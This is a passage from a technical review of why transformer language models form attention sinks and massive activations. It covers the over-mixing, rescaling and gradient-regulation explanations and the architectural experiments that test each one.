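A path goes from token $i$ to token $j$ in $L$ steps, and each step either moves to a later token or stays on the same token. For each step, the factor $\bar a$ sums the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for the residual connection if the path stays on the same token. The constant $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change.

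Suppose a model has one head per layer and every later token gives the start token 90 percent of its attention. Each move between two later tokens then contributes a factor of at most 0.1, so a path with three such moves contributes at most 0.001 before amplification. The start token attends only to itself, so it cannot pass on a change in a later token. Attention to the start token therefore does not mix the later tokens together.

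The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes its queries and keys. It is also only an upper limit, so reducing it does not prove that real sensitivity falls. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested sensitivity directly in Gemma 7B by changing one word, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking how other tokens changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-text marker, and with it the sink. However, Gemma models predict worse without the marker, so some of the extra sensitivity may come from using the model in a way it was not trained for.

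The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46 percent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model give the marker more than 80 percent of their attention on average, compared with 73 percent of heads in the 70-billion model and 78 percent in the 405-billion model. But a larger model has more heads, which may be more specialized and so have nothing to do for most tokens. If so, the increase would come from the need to turn individual heads off, whether or not over-mixing is a danger.

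The evidence on text length conflicts. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. Almost no sinks formed at 128 tokens, and many more formed with longer texts. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues still found sinks in more than 42 percent of heads when they trained 7-billion-parameter models on texts of at most 256 tokens. The validation losses in the smaller experiment were similar at all lengths, so a model can do without sinks when its texts are short enough. These runs do not show whether a model would perform worse without sinks on long texts, which is the more important question.

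Sinks can form even when the first token is not a special marker. In further training runs with models of the same size, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 65 percent of heads when training texts could start with any word, and in 91 percent when every text started with the marker. Validation loss was nearly the same in both cases. Removing the marker from the second model after training eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. That model depended on the marker, although training without it would have worked about as well.

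### A proof that some tasks require sinks

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax attention cannot solve a certain task without an attention sink. The task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does. Each sequence contains a start token, one trigger token at a random position $p$, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. The model has to output zero at every position except the trigger's. There, it has to output the average of all the tokens so far apart from the start token:

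$$y_p = \frac{1}{p-1} \sum_{k=2}^{p} x_k.$$

Each token vector has fixed entries that mark it as start, trigger or ordinary. The remaining entries are random for trigger and ordinary tokens and zero for the start token.

The first theorem covers models with a single attention layer. For any small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the model's worst-case error is low enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every token other than the trigger gives the start token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention.

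The proof is by contradiction:

1. At the first position, the start token can attend only to itself and the output must be zero. Its value vector must therefore be close to zero.
2. Suppose an ordinary token gives a substantial share of its attention to some ordinary token, possibly itself. Its output must still be close to zero, so the value vector of the token it attends to must also be close to zero.
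3. If this happens with more than a tiny probability, it must happen for two tokens that differ noticeably in one content entry.
4. Place each of these tokens just before a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the model cannot reproduce the difference because both value vectors are close to zero.

The same value matrix cannot both preserve a token's content for the trigger and suppress it for the other tokens. The other tokens must therefore avoid attending to that content, and under softmax their attention has to go to the start token.

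The result is weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions, but the theorem does not determine which. In Ran-Milo's experiments with four layers and four heads per layer, some heads had strong sinks and others had none.

A third theorem shows that the result depends on softmax. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly while giving the start token no attention. Trained models behaved the same way. In a one-layer model, non-trigger tokens gave nearly all their attention to the start token with softmax and almost none with ReLU.

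These theorems apply to models much simpler than transformers, with one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks, normalization or residual connections, though the multi-layer experiments did include residual connections. The task also provides a convenient sink, because the start token has no content and must produce zero. How much of a language model's work resembles this task is an empirical question. Besides the apostrophe head, Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and attends to the start token on Wikipedia text.

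The theorems concern attention weights and imply nothing about massive activations. The models they describe have no residual stream in which large values could build up. In the one-layer case, the start token enters as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the query and key matrices can give it a high score without any larger value. The proof that sinks are necessary therefore covers models that have sinks but no massive activations.

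### A needed function with a replaceable carrier

Three separate needs are easy to confuse. First, a head that is only occasionally useful needs a way to contribute little the rest of the time. Second, if its attention weights must sum to one over real tokens, the head needs an attention sink to contribute little, at least for tasks like Ran-Milo's. Third, for the sink to work reliably, the start token needs a recognizable key and a harmless value, and a massive activation can provide both in a pre-norm model.

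Each need depends on a different feature of the architecture, so the function can be necessary even if the massive activation is not. ReLU attention removes the sink, as does gated attention, in which a head can multiply its output by a number close to zero. Explicit biases keep the softmax but move the spare attention to a key that belongs to no token. Ran-Milo's theorem therefore doesn't cover models with these biases, because it requires the weights on real tokens to sum to at least a fixed positive amount. Changes to normalization can shrink the massive activation that usually accompanies the sink while leaving the sink on the start token.

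Giving a model a replacement does not guarantee that it will learn to use it, however. Owen and colleagues added explicit biases to a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters and trained it on 100 billion tokens. Its largest activation was 1,512, compared with 1,416 without the biases. Attention concentrated on the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6, then returned to the beginning-of-text marker. Average accuracy on downstream tasks was slightly lower with the biases, at 49.6 percent compared with 50.3 percent. In GPT-2, the biases did shrink the massive activations, but throughout training the model scored lower than the standard version on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The equal validation scores in the original experiment may therefore have hidden a small loss in performance.

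Owen and colleagues got better results when they combined the biases with the weight rescaling they had tested separately. The largest activation fell to 158, about 226 times the median, so the model no longer had massive activations by the usual definition. Its average accuracy was 52.0 percent, higher than the standard model's. Attention still concentrated on a few positions, as it did with every modification they tried on this model.

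The success of biases in removing massive activations from GPT-2 supports the bias view more strongly than the failure of biases alone in the Llama-style model counts against it. If massive activations disappear when another component can serve the same function, that component has probably replaced them. Their persistence is harder to interpret, because they may serve some other function, or the model may have learned to use the start token first, with no later training pressure to switch.

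## The view that they rescale the other dimensions

An and colleagues concluded that attention to the start token is useful because it scales down whatever else a head retrieves. Qiu and colleagues argue that large values in the residual stream have a similar effect through RMSNorm. One large entry raises the denominator shared by all dimensions, which shrinks every other entry. They call this outlier-driven rescaling. They tested it mainly on residual sinks, the fixed dimensions that stay large on most tokens, and only part of their evidence applies to massive activations.

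### How one entry shrinks the others

Consider a vector with four entries, (1, 2, 2, s), and suppose that all the gains are 1.

| s | Root-mean-square size | First three entries after RMSNorm | Last entry after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.67, 1.33, 1.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 40 | 20.1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.99 |

As s grows, the first three entries shrink but keep the same ratios to one another. A layer can therefore scale all the other dimensions up or down together by changing only s.

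In a wide vector, s has to be large because its square is added to the squares of all the other entries. The models that Qiu and colleagues trained have 2,048 dimensions. If the other entries have a magnitude of 1, s must be about 78 to halve them and about 450 to cut them to a tenth.

Softmax behaves in much the same way. If four tokens all have a score of 0, each receives a quarter of the attention. Raising one score to 3 gives that token 87 percent and leaves the others 4.3 percent each. If that token is an attention sink with a value vector close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a sixth of its size before the change.

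Qiu and colleagues also cite a precedent from image generation. In 2020, Karras and colleagues traced outliers in StyleGAN to normalization and found that the outliers scaled other signals. Weights that depended on the input could do the same scaling without normalization.

### Evidence that the large dimensions contribute little

With all gains at 1, the output of RMSNorm has the same length whatever s is, and a larger s only increases the outlier's share of it. To shrink the whole output, the model has to suppress the outlier after it has entered the denominator, which a small learned gain on the outlier's dimension does.

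Qiu and colleagues found such gains in outlier dimensions, including one of 0.006, compared with a mean near 1. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model with gated attention, the residual sink was in dimension 304. Most gains in that model stayed close to 1, but the gain for dimension 304 deviated in every layer and fell as low as 0.004. In the example with s = 40, a gain of 0.004 would reduce the last entry from 1.99 to 0.008, well below the other three. According to Qiu and colleagues, attention sinks have small value vectors for the same reason. In both cases, the outlier sets the scale but adds little to the output.

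They also prove a bound on the size of the output. Let $r = |h_d| / \lVert h \rVert$ be the outlier's share of the length of the vector $h$. Let $\gamma_{\max}$ be the largest gain in magnitude, and suppose that the outlier's gain is at most $\varepsilon\,\gamma_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{rms}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \varepsilon^2 r^2}.$$

For the vector (1, 2, 2, 4), $r$ is 0.8. If the outlier's gain is near zero and the other gains are 1, the bound is 0.6, which is the root-mean-square size of (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0). Increasing the outlier to $s = 40$ lowers the bound to 0.07. But if the outlier's gain $\varepsilon$ is also 1, the bound is the same for every $r$, so the argument works only for outlier dimensions with small gains.

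The small gains might instead merely protect the model from outliers that arise for unrelated reasons. Two earlier papers show that outliers can form without such gains. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that they still emerge when normalization has no trainable weights. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) replaced the separate gains in GPT-2 with one global scale, and the outliers persisted. It names the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, as the most likely cause. Small gains alone therefore cannot establish what the outliers are for. The rescaling view could still be right, since small weights in the next matrix can also suppress a dimension.

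Interventions are more informative about function. In a model with gated attention, clipping the residual stream at 10 raised the final loss by 0.003, so the large values apparently help slightly.

Research on individual neurons supports the general mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B that write mostly to directions the unembedding matrix hardly reads. When they write more, the final normalization shrinks everything else, which makes the prediction less confident but barely changes the ranking of possible tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) finds that such neurons keep their characteristic weights in models without normalization but can no longer affect the output this way. Trained models can therefore use a normalizer's denominator to control the scale of other activations. However,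 these neurons respond to the text, whereas a residual sink is present on nearly every token.

### Two substitutes for the large values

If residual sinks exist to rescale other dimensions, they should be smaller in a model that has another way to rescale those dimensions. Qiu and colleagues tried two other ways of rescaling them.

The first, PreAffine, multiplies the vector by a learned vector $\lambda$ before normalization:

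$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x).$$

Suppose the residual stream contains (1, 2, 2, 1) and $\lambda$ is (1, 1, 1, 4). The normalizer then receives (1, 2, 2, 4) and produces the same output as in the earlier example, although no entry in the stream exceeds 2. This works for a residual sink because the same dimension is large on almost every token, so one learned number can amplify it for all of them. A model trained with PreAffine amplified dimension 1326 before normalization, with a $\lambda$ entry that reached 7.19, and suppressed it afterwards, with an ordinary gain of only 0.06.

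GatedNorm puts a gate after normalization:

1. Compute $y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$ as usual.
2. Multiply $y$ by a learned matrix that reduces it to a few numbers (16, for example), apply SiLU, and use a second matrix to expand the result to the original width.
3. Apply a sigmoid, which turns every entry into a number between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply $y$ by these numbers, entry by entry.

In one formula, the output is

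$$\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 y)\big) \odot y.$$

GatedNorm's gate can halve an entry directly, without a large value elsewhere in the vector. It adds 3.7 million parameters to a model with 2 billion, about 0.2 percent, and increases latency by about 5 percent. With GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, so no dimension needed strong suppression any more.

A separate gate for each entry is more flexible than an outlier, which scales all the other dimensions by the same factor. The closest replacement for an outlier is therefore a single gate for the whole vector. Qiu and colleagues also tested this version and found that it reduced residual sinks about as much as separate gates did, but its final performance was close to the baseline's. This is good evidence that the residual sinks served to rescale the other dimensions. It also suggests that GatedNorm's better predictions come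 from its extra flexibility and not from the absence of outliers.

### The training runs

The main experiments used models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks where necessary to keep the number of parameters constant.

| Attention | Addition | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
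| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Linear | None | 510 | 1.933 |
| Linear | GatedNorm | 110 | 1.929 |

Both substitutes reduced the largest activation and slightly improved the loss. But Qiu and colleagues added neither to the standard model in the first row, the only one of the six with prominent massive activations. Gated attention had already weakened these activations, leaving mainly residual sinks, and linear attention had eliminated them. The comparisons are therefore evidence about residual sinks. The column of peaks can't be used to separate massive activations from residual sinks any further, because it gives only each model's maximum, not the token where it occurs.

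Replacing SiLU with a sigmoid in the feed-forward block keeps the gate values between 0 and 1, which makes very large outputs harder to produce. In the standard model, this lowered the peak activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. With gated attention, the sigmoid version had a slightly lower loss than the SiLU version (1.955 against 1.957). Adding GatedNorm to both changed the difference only from 0.002 to 0.003. Limiting large values therefore raised the loss only when attention had no gate, which suggests that the useful large values were mostly those that support attention sinks.

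Qiu and colleagues then trained larger models that combine linear attention with gated standard attention. With 7.4 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion training tokens, the models averaged 41.73 on 11 benchmarks without a substitute, 42.85 with PreAffine and 43.11 with GatedNorm. They also trained models with 24.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and tested them with weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. SmoothQuant, in the last column, shifts some of the difficulty of rounding from the activations to the weights.

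| Addition to the 24.6-billion model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

More than a third of GatedNorm's improvement at 16 bits comes from a single mathematics benchmark, where the score rose from 53.92 to 62.70. Its advantage at 4 bits is more consistent with the theory. Without SmoothQuant, rounding lowered the score by 1.4 points with GatedNorm, 1.8 with the unmodified model and 3.2 with PreAffine. PreAffine made rounding more harmful even though it halved the largest value in the residual stream, from 1,960 to 988. Qiu and colleagues explain that PreAffine only moves the outliers into the normalization step.

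Later work has found smaller or less reliable benefits. The Qwen team built the gate into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), adding GatedNorm to an ordinary pre-norm stream lowered the loss only from 1.789 to 1.787. The team values the gate mainly because it makes training more stable at high learning rates.

Developers at Yandex tried GatedNorm after the outputs of some feed-forward blocks grew rapidly and the training loss spiked. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that activations became smaller but outliers remained. Switching from SiLU to a sigmoid, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, stabilized the activations but lowered benchmark scores. GatedNorm worked in combination with another change to the residual stream, but it slowed training by about 5 percent, and the team chose to penalize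 large outputs directly.

Qiu's talk abstract, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, calls outliers themselves "essential mechanisms". The experiments support a narrower claim, that models benefit from some means of rescaling and that large residual values are one such means. Qiu and colleagues leave open why training benefits from rescaling.

### What carries over to the start token

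RMSNorm applies the same arithmetic to massive activations, but the effect is more extreme. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that in LLaMA2-7B, massive activations almost entirely determine the denominator and push ordinary values towards zero.

Residual sinks and massive activations differ in what remains after normalization. A small gain removes most of a residual sink, so the output consists mainly of the other dimensions at a reduced size. On the start token, the massive activations are what remains, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the attention sink's constant key to them. Massive activations therefore contribute directly, whereas Qiu and colleagues say residual sinks do not.

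In LLaMA2-7B, Li, Jiang and colleagues measured a start-token value in dimension 2533 that was about 260 times the average entry after normalization. If ordinary entries were around 0.2 before normalization, the ratio there was more than 7,000, which implies a gain about 30 times smaller than in other dimensions. The massive activation still dominates the normalized vector, so a small gain is not enough to show that a dimension serves only to set the scale.

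Massive activations can still contribute indirectly to rescaling, through the attention sink they help to create. Qiu and colleagues give much the same account. The evidence that sinks rescale a head's output comes from experiments with attention biases and gates, so for massive activations the rescaling view is largely the same as An and colleagues' version of the bias view.

A large constant can supply a bias and set the scale at the same time. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in the memory of linear-attention layers, where one fixed direction holds most of the stored magnitude. After normalization, this direction acts as a bias and sets the scale of the rest. Replacing it with its average over other texts raised the loss by only 0.002 nats per token. This constant is in a layer's memory and not in the residual stream, so the analogy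 is loose, but it shows that the two functions are compatible.

The two kinds of outlier also respond differently to changes in attention. Residual sinks persisted in the linear-attention models, which had no massive activations, and they persist in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. They evidently still serve a purpose when attention no longer requires a sink.

PreAffine is unlikely to replace massive activations, because its learned vector is the same for every token and so cannot amplify a dimension on the start token alone. As a different substitute, Peng and colleagues used a fixed mask that reserves some dimensions of the residual stream for the start token and the rest for all other tokens. The mask makes the start token's vector distinctive without a huge value to outweigh the token's content. Models with this mask performed about as well as models with gated attention.

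In Vemula's larger standard transformer, the outlier was about as large on other tokens as on the start token, so it resembled a residual sink more than a massive activation. The evidence from GatedNorm may therefore apply more directly to that outlier than to the one in the split model, which was concentrated on the start token.

GatedNorm could in principle replace massive activations, because its gates can differ between tokens and could suppress the start token's content. Adding it to a model with standard attention would test this. If the start token's activations shrank while the attention sinks remained, the explicit gate would have taken over part of the massive activations' function.

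## The view that they regulate gradients in training

During training, RMSNorm divides the gradient by the same number it used to divide the vector in the forward pass. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes massive activations useful. In their account, attention sinks cause the gradients of many tokens to collect on the start token, and RMSNorm shrinks them because the vector there is very large.

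This would explain why the values reach the thousands. In the earlier example of a vector with one large entry, raising that entry from 100 to 3,818 barely changes the input to attention, but it makes the gradient passed back about 38 times smaller.

### How gradients collect on the start token

The output of an attention head for the token at position $t$ is $y_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j$. If the start token's value vector $v_1$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, then $y_t$ changes by $a_{t1}\delta$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the prediction error with respect to $y_t$. Adding up the effects on all tokens gives

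$$\nabla_{v_1} = \sum_{t} a_{t1}\, g_t.$$

The attention weights that carry content forward therefore also carry gradients backward. Suppose every later token in a text of 1,000 tokens gives the start token 90 percent of its attention. If all the gradients $g_t$ were equal, the gradient reaching $v_1$ would be about 900 times as large as one of them. If they had equal lengths but unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the gradient reaching $v_1$ would be only about 28 times as long as one of them. The other 999 tokens share the remaining attention, so each receives a total weight of about 0.1 on average.

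Chen and colleagues prove a bound that covers the cases in between. If the gradients have a common average $\mu$ plus noise, the expected squared length of $\nabla_{v_1}$ is at least $M^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, where $M$ is the total attention that the start token receives. The bound is useful only if the gradients share a direction, which is an assumption about training that the architecture does not guarantee.

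The start token's key also collects gradients from later tokens, but each gradient contains the factor $v_1 - y_t$. When token $t$ attends almost entirely to the start token, $y_t$ is close to $v_1$ and this factor is small. The start token's query receives no gradient because the start token can attend only to itself.

### How RMSNorm shrinks them

Let $y = \gamma \odot x / r$ be the output of RMSNorm, where $r$ is the root-mean-square size of $x$. A change in $x$ affects both the numerator and the denominator. Working out both effects, and leaving aside the tiny constant under the root, gives

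$$\nabla_x = \frac{1}{r}\left(u - \frac{x \cdot u}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,x\right), \qquad u = \gamma \odot \nabla_y.$$

The bracket removes the part of $u$ that points along $x$, so it cannot be longer than $u$. It follows that

$$\lVert \nabla_x \rVert \le \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{r}\,\lVert \nabla_y \rVert,$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest gain in magnitude. Since only the direction of the input matters, a nudge of a given size has less effect on a long vector than on a short one.

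When a gradient of length 1 passes back through RMSNorm with gains of 1, its length becomes at most 0.021 for a token with a root-mean-square size of 47, which is close to the earlier example with two massive activations. For a token with a size of 0.2, the limit is 5, which is 235 times larger.

The massive activation shrinks only the part of the gradient that passes back through the block. The residual stream also carries the gradient directly back, bypassing the block and its RMSNorm, and the block's reduced contribution is added to this direct gradient.

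### Gradient sinks in trained models

Chen and colleagues call the concentration of gradients on one token a gradient sink. They measure the length of the gradient at the normalized input of each attention block and compare the start token with the average of the next 31 positions. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained themselves and in released ones such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. As expected from the formulas, the larger gradient at the start token came mostly from the value vectors and to a lesser extent from the keys. The gradients for the released models were computed after training, so they may differ from the gradients during training.

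They also traced the gradient back through individual attention blocks. On the start token, it grew enormously inside the block, and RMSNorm then shrank it most where the residual vector was largest. In most layers, adding the block's contribution left the norm of the residual stream's gradient about the same. In the feed-forward blocks, growth was much less concentrated on the start token, which supports the claim that attention is the source.

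These measurements show that large vectors damp large gradients, as the mathematics requires. They do not explain why training makes the vectors large. A small gradient does not directly lower the prediction error. RMSNorm also removes the component of the gradient along $x$, so the blocks that read the vector give it no gradient towards a greater length. An earlier version of the paper acknowledged that it mainly explains why massive activations are useful once a gradient sink exists, and that it does not fully explain how training produces them.

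### V-scale, a different way to shrink the gradients

If massive activations are a response to concentrated gradients, they should shrink when something else weakens those gradients. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced each value vector $v$ by

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}\, v.$$

They call this modification V-scale. The positive number $C$ starts at the typical squared length of a value vector, and each head then learns its own $C$. V-scale leaves long value vectors almost unchanged but shrinks short ones, along with the gradients that pass back through them. If $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is 1 percent of $C$, the gradient's component along $v$ shrinks to about 3 percent of its original size, and its components perpendicular to $v$ shrink to about 1 percent. V-scale mostly affects the start token, whose value vector is usually much shorter than those of other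 tokens.

Chen and colleagues trained V-scale models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters on 10 to 26 billion tokens, and compared each with a standard model trained on the same data with the same settings. With V-scale, attention sinks remained strong and in several layers grew slightly stronger. The start token's residual vector and the feed-forward outputs that produce massive activations became clearly smaller. V-scale did not make prediction worse. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity on WikiText was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it, and average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 52.2 percent with V-scale and 51.6 percent without it.

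V-scale also shrinks the value vectors, which complicates the result. The start token's value vector then needs to be only moderately short for its contribution to almost vanish. In the bias view, a massive activation helps keep that contribution small, so V-scale could make massive activations unnecessary for this reason alone. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control that changes only the backward pass. The control also kept the sinks and suppressed the massive activations, which is the best evidence that gradients matter and not just the output of attention.

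Even the control fits two explanations. The large vector may be a response that protects the model from the concentrated gradient, as Chen and colleagues believe. Or the concentrated gradient may simply drive the weights of the early feed-forward blocks to extreme values. Weakening the gradient would reduce massive activations in either case, but they would serve a purpose only in the first.

V-scale also solves only part of the problem. In the 0.3-billion model, the gradient ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6, so the start token still received more gradient than its neighbours. V-scale does not change gradients that arrive through keys. Large activations became less extreme but did not disappear. When Chen and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, with one fixed activation scale for all tokens, perplexity in the 1-billion model rose to 33.6 without V-scale and to 25.5 with it.

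### Collective size and changing dimensions

The bound on the gradient depends on the size of the whole vector, so it should not matter which dimensions supply that size. McClendon and colleagues tested this in a model with 51 million parameters by removing the weights that write to one dimension at a time, then measuring the size of the start token's vector and its gradient. If the gradient is inversely proportional to size, the product of the two should stay constant. The product was 0.94 after they removed the largest dimension and between 0.89 and 0.95 after they removed each of the other large ones.

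The result fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because removing the largest dimension changed the token's size by only about 5 percent. If the reported products are relative to the intact model, as the method suggests, the product would have been about 0.95 even if the gradient had not changed at all. Comparisons between training runs give better evidence that no single dimension is special.

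As in the Pythia models, the leading dimension of the 51-million-parameter model depended on the random seed, and was 207 with one seed and 263 with another. The number of leading dimensions, the layer where they first appear and the token that carries them also varied. In the first run, the leading dimension changed from 221 to 308 to 207, where it settled by about step 5,000 of 40,000.

The vector's size becomes concentrated in fewer dimensions as training continues. In Pythia-410m, the top three dimensions accounted for 55 percent of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 percent at step 143,000. In a fully trained model, massive activations therefore account for almost all of the vector size that damps gradients.

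### Removing a dimension and letting training continue

McClendon and colleagues also tested whether training actively maintains massive activations. They made copies of a partly trained model and changed the weights that write to one dimension:

1. In one copy, they left the weights unchanged.
2. In another, they set the weights to zero in every layer, since several layers write to the same dimension.
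3. In a third, they doubled them.
4. They then trained all copies for another 200 to 300 steps on the same data in the same order, with the learning rate held fixed.

Training restored the missing massive activation. It also brought the doubled one back down, at least during the later phase, when activations were already declining. A randomly chosen dimension with weights of similar size responded less, but its activations were also much smaller, so the difference may not mean that massive activations receive special treatment.

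To test whether training responds to the massive activation itself or to the vector's total size, the researchers enlarged the vector by the same amount in two ways. They doubled the massive activation alone in one copy and scaled up the 16 largest dimensions together in another. The first change distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much, yet training removed similar shares of the excess size, 73 percent in the first copy and 71 percent in the second. Training apparently responds to the vector's total size, regardless of which dimensions contribute to it.

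The return of a massive activation is weaker evidence for a necessary function than it may seem, because the rest of the model had already learned to read from that dimension, and restoring it was probably the quickest way to reduce the error. The experiment did not test whether the model would build a substitute elsewhere if that dimension were blocked. McClendon and colleagues also ran it only at 51 million parameters, where other dimensions are close in size to the largest. In fully trained Pythia-410m, the leading dimensions are about 17 times as large as the rest, and training might respond differently there.

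### Weight decay limits their growth

The gradient bound only requires a vector to be large enough to keep its gradient below some level. A larger vector would also work, so the theory does not predict where growth stops. McClendon and colleagues find that this depends largely on weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

When training continued from a point near the peak without weight decay, the typical activation kept growing. With weight decay, it fell by 11 percent, even at a constant learning rate. Massive activations were noisier and levelled off in that comparison. In separate runs at four strengths of weight decay, $\lambda$, stronger decay made massive activations peak earlier and at lower values. The peak was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved it.

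A simple balance reproduces this relationship. Let $m$ be the size of the massive activation, and assume that it is proportional to the size of the weights that write it. If the push from training weakens as $c/m$ while decay pulls back with strength $\lambda m$, growth stops when

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}.$$

McClendon and colleagues chose the form $c/m$ because it matches the measured exponent, so the model's fit to that exponent is not an independent prediction. The model also covers only the rise and the peak. The activation later fell even though the writing weights kept growing under the usual level of decay, and the researchers could not identify why.

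Weight decay also affects massive activations in much larger models. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned it off in their 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275. Perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4, and the share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0 to 33.8 percent. The activation grew even though fewer sinks should mean less concentrated gradients. The learning rate also mattered. At a quarter of its usual value, the largest activation was only 1,447, though perplexity rose to 11.8.

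These results make it unlikely that training adjusts massive activations to the exact size that gradient regulation requires. Gradient regulation could still require a minimum size, which a value of 3,818 may far exceed.

### Why the size gathers in a few dimensions

Gradient regulation could explain why the start token needs a long vector, but a long vector does not need extreme entries. A vector with 4,096 entries of about 41 is as long as one whose only nonzero entry is 2,622. RMSNorm would shrink the gradient by the same factor for both, but none of the entries of about 41 would count as a massive activation.

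The optimizer may explain the concentration. Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Each step is roughly the first average divided by the square root of the second, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move as fast as one with a large gradient. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the gradient's push on the weights behind large dimensions was around 0.0001 before the optimizer rescaled it, far below the weight-decay coefficient of 0.01, but exceeded that coefficient afterward.

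Adam also treats the individual dimensions as special. If two weights have steady gradients of 3 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first, while Adam moves equally along both. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradients into about 2.2 and 2.1. Adam again takes equal steps in the new coordinates, but in the old ones this is a step along the first weight alone. Adam's training path therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike that of gradient descent. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah that ruled out normalization and limited numerical precision as causes of outlier dimensions and attributed them to Adam.

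Massive activations can still regulate gradients when a model is trained with Adam, because Adam rescales the gradient for each weight only after the contributions of all tokens have been summed. If the start token's contribution is far larger than the others, it can dominate the direction of the update. A long start-token vector reduces that contribution before the contributions are summed.

### Changing the optimizer and the softmax

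*From Attention to Activation* tests the optimizer explanation with OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. This removes the special status that the model's individual dimensions have in Adam.

The same paper changes the softmax to address attention sinks separately. Its softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator:

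$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(z_{tj})}{1 + \sum_{i \le t} \exp(z_{ti})},$$

where $z_{tj}$ is the attention score. The weights can now sum to less than one, so a head with nothing to fetch can give every token a weight near zero. With both changes, models with up to 1.4 billion parameters predicted as well as standard ones.

Results from four versions of a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters show the effect of each change. All four use an RMSNorm with a single gain for all dimensions.

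| Change | Perplexity | Largest value, start token | Largest value, other tokens | Kurtosis, start token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 515 | 142 |
| softmax-1 | 22.7 | 1,134 | 968 | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 4,285 | 433 | 446 | 20 |
| Both | 22.8 | 318 | 262 | 10 | 7 |

Softmax-1 reduced the share of cases in which the start token received the most attention from 53 to 2 percent, and brought the token's largest value close to that of other tokens. The outliers on other tokens, which resemble residual sinks, hardly changed. OrthoAdam, by contrast, greatly reduced those outliers but left a value of 4,285 on the start token. Adam therefore cannot be the whole explanation for massive activations, although it may be the main reason for residual sinks.

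This result fits the gradient-regulation view, because without an attention sink few gradients collect on the start token. It fits the bias view equally well, because softmax-1 gives heads another way to contribute little. Softmax-1 is mathematically the same as an explicit attention bias whose key and value are both zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues had tried that bias, and massive activations still formed. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because values above 1,000 also remained with softmax-1 alone, though no longer mainly on the start token.

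*From Attention to Activation* treats sinks and outliers as unrelated problems, but its results suggest that they interact. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing: the largest start-token value was 4,686, compared with 4,623 for Adam. Softmax-1 alone reduced it to 1,340, and the two together reduced it to 161. OrthoAdam also failed in GPT-2 when RMSNorm had a separate gain for each dimension. Such gains build a distinction between dimensions into the architecture, whichever optimizer is used.

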